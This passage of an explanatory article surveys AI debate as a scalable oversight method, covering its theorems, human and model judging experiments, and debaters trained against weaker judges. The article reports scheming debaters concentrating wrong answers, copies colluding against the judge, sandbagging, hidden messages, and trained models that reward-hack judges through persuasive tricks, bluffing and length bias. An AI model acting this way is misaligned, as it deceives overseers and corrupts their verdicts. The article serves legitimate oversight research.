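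A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and he again gives each a 99% chance, an honest Alice gains only 0.01, which the small errors of any real estimator can easily hide. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that can tolerate small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better. Suppose the conclusion is that most of the forty trials favour the drug, which requires at least 21.

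| Alice's argument | False parts needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred steps, all of which must be true | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| 21 of the 40 trials favour the drug | 1 of 21 | 21 |
| 30 of the 40 trials favour the drug | 10 of 30 | 3 |

If Alice cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, she will lose the debate when she defends it. Developers then miss a correct answer, but Bob can still defeat false claims whether or not the arguments for them are stable.

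The guarantee for Bob is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a good reply that needs only moderately more computation than hers, but the reply may depend on her strategy. Honesty is therefore part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, rather than a dominant strategy for both players. Alice's strategy keeps changing during training, so Bob may have to keep learning new replies.

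The guarantee also covers only average accuracy across questions. In one version of the theorem, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if, for nearly all of them, she has a stable argument and can answer its parts. When ρ is 3 and the argument has four levels, each of these two conditions can fail on at most about one question in 24,000. A scheming model could still give all its wrong answers on the few questions that matter to its goal.

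Finally, the computation the proof allows Bob grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10^36 for forty, so Alice would have to present the trials a few at a time, which could make her argument less stable.

### Choosing a claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same measure of stability but give Bob an easier task:

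1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that could do more to change the conclusion. Alice then has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the lowest level, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

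Suppose Alice says that 30 of the 40 trials favour the drug, but at most 20 do. At least 10 of her 30 claims are false, so if Bob picks one of the 30 at random, he has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a false one. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so with *d* levels a single debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

If ρ is 3 at each of four levels, that probability is 1/81. Running the debate 242 times gives a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, and one loss is enough to reject her answer because an honest Alice never loses. The 242 debates require 242 human judgements, whereas a complete tree with forty branches at each split would have 2.56 million questions at the bottom.

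Honesty is again a dominant strategy, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims combine to support the conclusion, and he doesn't need to know which ones are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not look inside. In our example, any protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 73 answers about what a person would say, including the answers that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate asks the judge only one question, but the limit still applies because its debaters have to work through the entire written record.

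The random choice doesn't make obfuscated arguments easier to check. If ρ is 21 at each of four levels, the developers would need more than 580,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. Alice loses at step 2 if she relies on an obfuscated argument, even a sound one. This rule is reasonable for a literature review, where no single trial should decide the result. It does more harm when a conclusion depends on a long chain of steps, as it might in a safety assessment.

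### A correct verdict and a misleading selection of evidence

The theorems so far are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Suppose the judge correctly decides that the drug lowers blood pressure. Alice could have supported this with any of thirty trials, and she chose the ones in which a competing drug did badly. Everything she said was true, but the judge now underrates the competing drug.

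In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's predictions about human judgement only have to be approximately right, so she could send the hidden messages that Holland and colleagues study by shifting those predictions slightly up or down. The information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the size of the shift, so shifts half as large convey a quarter as much per round. The result measures how much information the debate conveys, not how badly the selected trials would mislead the judge.

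Debate can partly address selective evidence when the selection affects the verdict. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could combine true claims into a misleading argument, so they let the honest debater dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. Bob could use this rule to bring up the trials that Alice left out. But he has no reason to correct the judge's opinion of the competing drug, because that wouldn't help him win.

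Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This makes it harder for Alice to keep shifting her predictions, but it gives the judge more work. It addresses only the kind of hidden communication they studied, and it would miss a biased selection of accurate statements, which would contain no such errors.

### Certifying an answer and learning it

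A theorem that honest debaters win doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts and never see the correct answers. Each verdict shows only how the judge responded to the arguments they made.

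Debaters cannot learn to solve some specially constructed problems while they compete, but they can learn to solve them with a small, fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. Cooperating means choosing arguments that make the judge's verdict informative, without trying to mislead the judge. Competition can therefore be a bad way to discover an answer even when it is a good way to test one.

Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than we might expect. Take a problem that a learner can master with 10 mistakes when all the feedback is correct, and suppose that 20 rounds of feedback are wrong. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary learner who sees the answers after each round would make about 44 mistakes:

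20 + √(20 × 10) + 10 ≈ 44

For some debate problems of the same initial difficulty, the corresponding number is 20 × 10 = 200.

Lechner and colleagues designed these as worst cases, and they don't show that language models will fail to learn from debate. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models to start training with extensive knowledge of how people judge things, which should make learning much easier. Only training experiments can show how much easier. But the objection does rule out an inference made in many informal arguments for debate, from "the judge can verify the answer" directly to "the model will learn to give it".

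### Debaters that cooperate against the judge

Two debaters might also agree to deceive the judge. They are often copies of one model, so if the model has a hidden goal, both debaters probably have it. Bob could respond to a false claim about the monitors with a weak objection and let Alice win. Alice gains what Bob loses, so their combined score stays the same. By taking turns losing, they could each win about 500 of 1,000 debates, just as two equally good honest debaters would.

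Irving and colleagues note that playing a zero-sum game repeatedly doesn't change the best way to play it. Either conspirator could win more often by breaking the agreement and exposing the other's lie. As with other helpers, this incentive is much weaker for a scheming model, which might accept a few losses to protect its goal. Training could still end the collusion by rewarding a copy that exposed the other, but only if some copy occasionally did so. Developers have the same problem with a sandbagging model that never makes a real effort.

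The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume at least one debater plays honestly. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, Alice's answer stands if Bob raises no objection.

The protocol of Li and colleagues may be less vulnerable, because Bob only performs a calculation and makes a random choice. An ordinary program could in principle do both, at least for simple rules such as a majority vote, and it would share no goal with Alice. Someone would still have to confirm that her subclaims, if true, would establish her conclusion.

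### Who answers the last question?

All four theorems assume that the check at the end of the debate gives the right answer. As Irving and colleagues put it, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

| Protocol | What the debaters need | What the judge does at the end | Status of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power | Checks one simple claim | Wins under optimal play |
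| Doubly-efficient debate | A complete record that people could check | Checks one disputed step, with many raters if people disagree | Dominant strategy |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument with parts that Alice can answer | Decides one remaining claim | Equilibrium, for the average question |
| Instance-optimal debate (Li and colleagues) | A stable argument with parts that Alice can answer | Decides one remaining claim in each of many debates | Dominant strategy |

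In the last three protocols, the final check is a query to an "oracle" that represents human judgement. The theorems define the correct answer as the one that follows from the oracle's replies. They therefore guarantee the verdict that people would reach with time to judge every step, which matches the ground truth only if people judge the steps correctly. In the caffeine example, if 75% of raters would wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by predicting their mistake, so she is rewarded for behaving like the human simulator in the diamond example.

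Even occasional mistakes cause problems. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer at random 1% of the time. Over 242 debates, an honest Alice would lose at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^242 ≈ 91%

so a single loss would no longer be a good reason to reject her answer. The developers could instead compare how often she loses with how often the judge is wrong, but they would need an answer key to measure the judge's error rate. A dishonest Alice could also split her claims in ways that lead to questions the judge usually gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong on some set of questions as an open problem in 2023.

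If a published study shows that the monitors give false readings, Bob can win by showing the judge the relevant passage, even if the judge had never heard of the study. If no such study exists and every specialist trusts the monitors, the judge will probably trust them too, and Bob will lose even though he is right. The judge also can't look up how much the lack of benefit in patients over seventy should count against the drug, so if the debate comes down to that question, the judge's opinion decides it.

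## Do judges reach the truth more often with debate?

The theorems describe perfect debaters and a judge who answers the last question correctly. Researchers have also staged debates with ordinary people and language models as debaters, and counted how often the judge picked the right answer. In almost all the experiments below, researchers only told the debaters what to argue and did not train them against the judge.

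The results depend on whether the judge lacks evidence or skill. A judge who hasn't opened the report of the largest blood-pressure trial has an evidence gap, and one paragraph from it would settle the claim about older patients. If the judge has the report open but can't follow its statistics, that is a skill gap, and pointing to the right page won't help much.

### When the judge can't read the text

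Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one. People or models with access to the text argued for each answer, and a judge who hadn't read it chose one of the two answers.

In the first attempts, debate did not make judges more accurate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the story, a short written argument for each answer, and some quotations. The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't. The two arguments never responded to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi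 and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. These judges could skim the story for themselves, so the arguments had less to add.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story themselves. Debaters could show them short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters and judges came from New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported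 a similar experiment with models as debaters.

| Who argued and who judged | Judge without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, models judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

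In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges who could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between judges who saw none of the story and judges who could read all of it. In the debates between people, the judge saw an average of only 3.5% of the story.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a second model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate when both debaters used this method and less accurate when a lone adviser used it. This is encouraging for debate because developers expect future models to be more persuasive.

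The models of that period were poor liars, however. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges advised by GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates between people are therefore better evidence about skilled deception than debates between models, though the experiment was small (154 debates and 96 sessions with an adviser) and the researchers introduced the adviser partway through. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A stronger honest debater might have won some of these, but would presumably face a stronger opponent.

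### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In these experiments, the researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. This makes debate look better than it would if it were compared with an adviser who tries to give the right answer.

We can estimate the effect from the human advisers. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong answer. Since their overall accuracy was 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the right one:

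0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 60% = 74%

Now suppose the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time. If judges respond to its arguments as before, their accuracy is

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

This is slightly higher than the 84% they reached with debate. The calculation is rough, because judges would probably trust such an adviser more, and the questions it got wrong would probably be harder than average.

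Michael and colleagues chose the adviser that is wrong half the time as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. This is a sensible comparison for an evaluator worried about misaligned models, because a model that lies only when lying helps its goal can still have high average accuracy.

Some of the benefit of debate also comes just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested trained debaters and found that judges answered 56.7% of the harder questions correctly with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who defended opposite answers separately, and 65.7% with a debate.

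### When the judge has the evidence but lacks the skill

If a judge lacks only evidence, a debater can supply it in a quotation, which the judge just has to read. A judge who is less skilled than the debaters has to follow an argument, which may take much the same skill as answering the question.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four did best when they read the article themselves. In the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

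Debate beat the half-wrong adviser on these questions too. The table compares debate with a harder baseline, the judge's own unaided answer, on the five sets without images. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
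| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a little or not at all. These two are the most informative judges here, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as skilled as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions, and that some training in judging might help.

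In other tests, the adviser, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article. Judges believed a lone adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, judges did somewhat worse than with a lone adviser if the model had chosen correctly, and much better if it had chosen wrongly.

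On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with this adviser than with debate, as we would expect from the calculation above. A developer who cared only about average accuracy would pick the adviser for those questions, but one who suspected the model of being misaligned should prefer debate, because it does better when the model is wrong.

### When does a critic help?

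*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so its only disadvantage is that it is less skilled.

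They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added difficult mathematics problems. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who approved every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.38.

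| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With the defence and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
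| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Judges were significantly more accurate with the critic than with the proposer's defence alone in five of the eight rows. Compared with reading only the solution, debate clearly improved accuracy in three rows and modestly improved it in a fourth. In mathematics, the proposer's defence made all three judges less accurate than they were with only the solution, and for gpt-oss, adding the critic only restored the lost accuracy.

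Using the puzzles and code, Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three rows where debate helped and failed in the other two:

- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, for example by running through a suggested test case, instead of summarising it as testimony.

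Every model that served as a critic was better at checking than at solving, so this alone wasn't enough.

The second condition is visible in the transcripts. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 91–100% of the debates they judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 31%, compared with 82% of its correct verdicts with an adviser. The critic's presence seems to have led this judge to check less often. Because the two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

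Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions (a drop of 7–10 percentage points) and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Their scores ended up within three points of the critic's. They may have checked its arguments and found them sound, or simply adopted its verdict. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, saying that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it classifies correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems may explain part of that drop, because critics are more often wrong about them.

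When a judge defers to the critic, the verdict is only as trustworthy as the critic. In these experiments, the critic had no reason to mislead anyone and was free to agree with the proposer. A commenter on the later post called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it isn't adversarial. The results are good evidence that a second opinion from a capable, well-meaning helper improves a weak judge's verdicts, but only weak evidence about a helper that is trying to get a bad solution accepted.

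Letting the two sides answer each other did not clearly help. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement scored about as well as those who read the whole exchange, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In the debates between people, however, judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the cases they got wrong. The theorems rely on many rounds to narrow a disagreement to something the judge can settle, and untrained models may not be using the extra rounds for that.

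### Checks that make judging worse

In one small experiment, judges did worse with a fact-checker, though we might expect it to help them check what debaters say. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated questions about invented countries. Each country had a page-long description that only the debaters could read. With the fact-checker, the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a statement from the debate. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

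| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The figure for 20 questions comes from 39 debates, and each of the others comes from 318. One question more than quadrupled the larger judge's failure rate. The smaller judge's failure rate also rose, but that could be chance.

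In about 60% of the cases where checking misled the larger judge, the judge had asked about a true statement from the honest debater and received a wrong answer. For example, it asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". A better fact-checker would prevent many of these mistakes.

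The smaller judge's usual mistake is more worrying. In about 80% of its cases, it asked whether a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was correct, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater was more reliable. A debater defending the false sentence about older patients could exploit this by correctly reporting the trial's size and inviting the judge to check it.

Passing a check means little if a false conclusion would probably have passed it too, as with the people who researched GPT-4's answers and found no contradiction. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for this in a procedure for questioning a single model. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks requirements picked at random, as the reviewer did with the forty studies, and accepts the claim only after a preset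 number of checks have passed.

The bound on the chance of accepting a false claim holds even if the model tries to deceive, and it allows for the organiser's mistakes. But someone has to know beforehand how likely each check is to expose a false claim. This is easy for a schedule with a list of requirements and very difficult for a review that may have gone wrong in ways nobody has listed.

### People and models as judges

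A judge may also start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing for a different statement. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

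The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). Among people who talked to a single, half-wrong adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people are too few to be confident that debate left them better than chance. People who start below 50% can also improve without learning anything. A debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised the average to 50%, producing about half of the observed gain.

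When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges who had read debates and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Model judges started from a very different position. These are the results for five commercial models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
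|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be chance. Claude's accuracy also fell with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041), so the problem may be less with debate than with reading a persuasive case for something false. Three small open models also did worse after debates, most clearly Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

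Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges on these questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that the model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. This fits the reading experiments, where judges gained most when they lacked the facts.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

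### Questions without an agreed answer

Researchers could count right verdicts in all these experiments because they had an answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19, comes closest to testing debate on contested questions. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after talking to a single adviser. Single advisers also made more of these judges surer of wrong answers. These results suggest that debate can help when people have strong feelings about a subject. However, the claims were still factual, and the researchers knew which were true.

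Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own that did use subjective questions and found that judges can favour whichever debater speaks second. Because speaking order shouldn't matter, an experiment like this can expose bias in judges without an answer key, though it can't measure whether debate brought them closer to a correct answer.

Even the reading questions were sometimes arguable. After 10% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the official answer as completely ambiguous. The judge then had to guess what the question's author had in mind. The researchers point out that when a real user asks an ambiguous question, the answer depends on that person's situation and values, and a debater could steer the judge towards a framing that works against the judge's interests.

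Open-ended work also makes the debaters' task harder. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied two answers and made sure somebody defended the right one. A critic of the literature review has to notice a problem among forty studies before it can argue about it. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could expose the hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they say they haven't tested this.

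The conditions they identified are also hard to check when a task has no answer key. For example, to find out whether a critic judges research proposals better than the judge does, developers would need proposals whose quality they already knew.

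## Does an amplified judge hold up when a model is trained against it?

In nearly all of those experiments, the debaters had never learned what persuades the judge. Developers who use debate in training would have a model argue before the same judge many thousands of times and reinforce whatever wins. A judge who does well in single debates may still have weaknesses that a model finds over a long training run.

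### Why training is the harder test

Suppose a judge is usually reliable but accepts any solution that contains a certain kind of empty reassurance. An untrained model writes such a reassurance once in a thousand solutions. In a test of 200 debates, there is an 82% chance that it never appears, so the judge looks sound. In a training run with 100,000 attempts, it would appear about 100 times at the same rate. Each success also makes the model more likely to write the reassurance again, so a rare error can become common during training.

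Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One reward model played the part of the ground truth, and they optimised a language model against imperfect copies of it. The true reward rose at first and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of several outputs, a simple curve described the result:

true reward = α*d* − β*d*²

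Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient α reflects what the scores get right, and β reflects the growing harm from their errors. The imperfect score follows a similar curve with a much lower β. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 for both curves and β = 0.02 for the score but 0.1 for the true reward.

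| Distance from the starting model, *d* | Score the developer sees | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 5, but the middle column does not show where the peak is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimisation" for the stage after the peak.

Developers might be able to anticipate some of the damage. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's flaws a model learns to exploit in training, so that developers can screen judges beforehand. This screening covers only the flaws someone has thought to look for.

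### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study, separate from the 2024 one with untrained debaters, in which they trained a strong model on debates before a weaker judge. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

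Each debate had four steps:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

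The baseline runs used ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the "RLAIF" in the paper's title. They had no Bob, and the judge read only Alice's solution. Another run replaced the judge with an automatic check against the answer key, to show what training on ground truth could achieve. In the baseline and debate runs, the researchers used the key only for measurement.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy began to fall. The researchers also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). A judge who accepts nearly everything scores close to 0, even if most of the solutions are right. The match worsened steadily in the baseline runs but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

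The transcripts help explain the difference. Less than a third of the way through baseline training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained a persuasive tactic unrelated to mathematics. By 60%, almost all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the same set of tricks.

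| What Alice's reward came from | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the first row and the last that debate covers. With the unrounded figures, it is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

A gain of 2 percentage points looks large here because the whole gap is less than 5. Alice had already gained about 6 points from the judge alone. The percentage is also imprecise. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, and the other figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The real uncertainty is greater. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident, and the figure for the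 answer key comes from a single run. The claim that debate did somewhat better than the judge alone has better support, from four debate runs and three baseline runs.

### A peak that nobody can see

The researchers used the answer key to find the best point in each run. Developers who need an AI judge because they have no key can't do this. They see only a rising reward, which gives them no reason to stop training.

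Comparing the two peaks therefore flatters the baseline. Suppose developers stop training after the baseline model's accuracy has fallen to 65%, while the debate model has stayed near its peak. (The 65% is invented for illustration.) The gap recovered at that moment would be

(74.7 − 65) / (77.3 − 65) ≈ 79%

and the advantage of debate would be almost 10 percentage points instead of 2. Kenton and colleagues regard this stability as more important in practice than the higher peak, and for an evaluator without an answer key they are surely right.

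Stopping training early as a rule is a poor substitute, because stopping too soon also loses accuracy. Debate needs more training steps to reach its peak, since half of each batch trains Bob and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They don't know why accuracy then levels off below the level reached with the answer key.

Simpler changes to the judging didn't have the same effect. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, reward hacking came faster than in the baseline. Asking Alice to set out her work in short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a steeper decline.

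A further experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. Everything happened faster, and the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than the skill of solving them. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to fool the judge in general from a few tasks on which the judge is easy to fool. For example, a model that learned from one literature review that the judge doesn't check subgroup results could exploit this in all later reviews of any drug.

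### A second round for a weaker judge

The judge in the main experiment could solve two-thirds of the problems unaided, which is more than we can expect from an overseer of a far more capable model. The researchers therefore weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself, and the baseline model exploited it sooner.

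A critique from Bob slowed this down, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the ordinary judge with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal, perhaps because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable. Extra rounds made little difference in most of the experiments with untrained debaters, so the weakened judge's result is some of the first evidence that they can help a judge that is too weak for the task.

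In those rounds, Bob mostly bluffed, alleging mistakes that Alice hadn't made, and Alice answered with more forceful persuasion. In theory, each exchange should instead narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it. The judge did focus more on mathematical details when it saw the rebuttal, so the exchange was of some use, but we can't yet say that the debate worked for the reasons the theory gives.

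### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also has an incentive to mislead. Suppose 74% of Alice's solutions are correct. If Bob always helps the judge reach the right verdict, he wins only the other 26% of debates. To win more, he has to get correct solutions rejected. He also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes his critique, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise.

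Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words all prevented this, with similar results. The researchers think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players somehow.

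Even with the limit, Bob often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end, although his usual prompt told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. A different prompt, which told him to attack every solution, produced the same behaviour after training.

The researchers are willing to accept some of this. Developers use only Alice's opening solution after training, so Bob can argue as hard as possible against any solution, right or wrong. This makes sense if his objections are still more effective against wrong solutions than right ones. But a word limit that stops him from wearing the judge down may also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. A critic could name the faulty blood-pressure monitor and cite the page that proves it in 150 words, but would probably need more to show that a review gives unfair weight to some of its forty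 studies.

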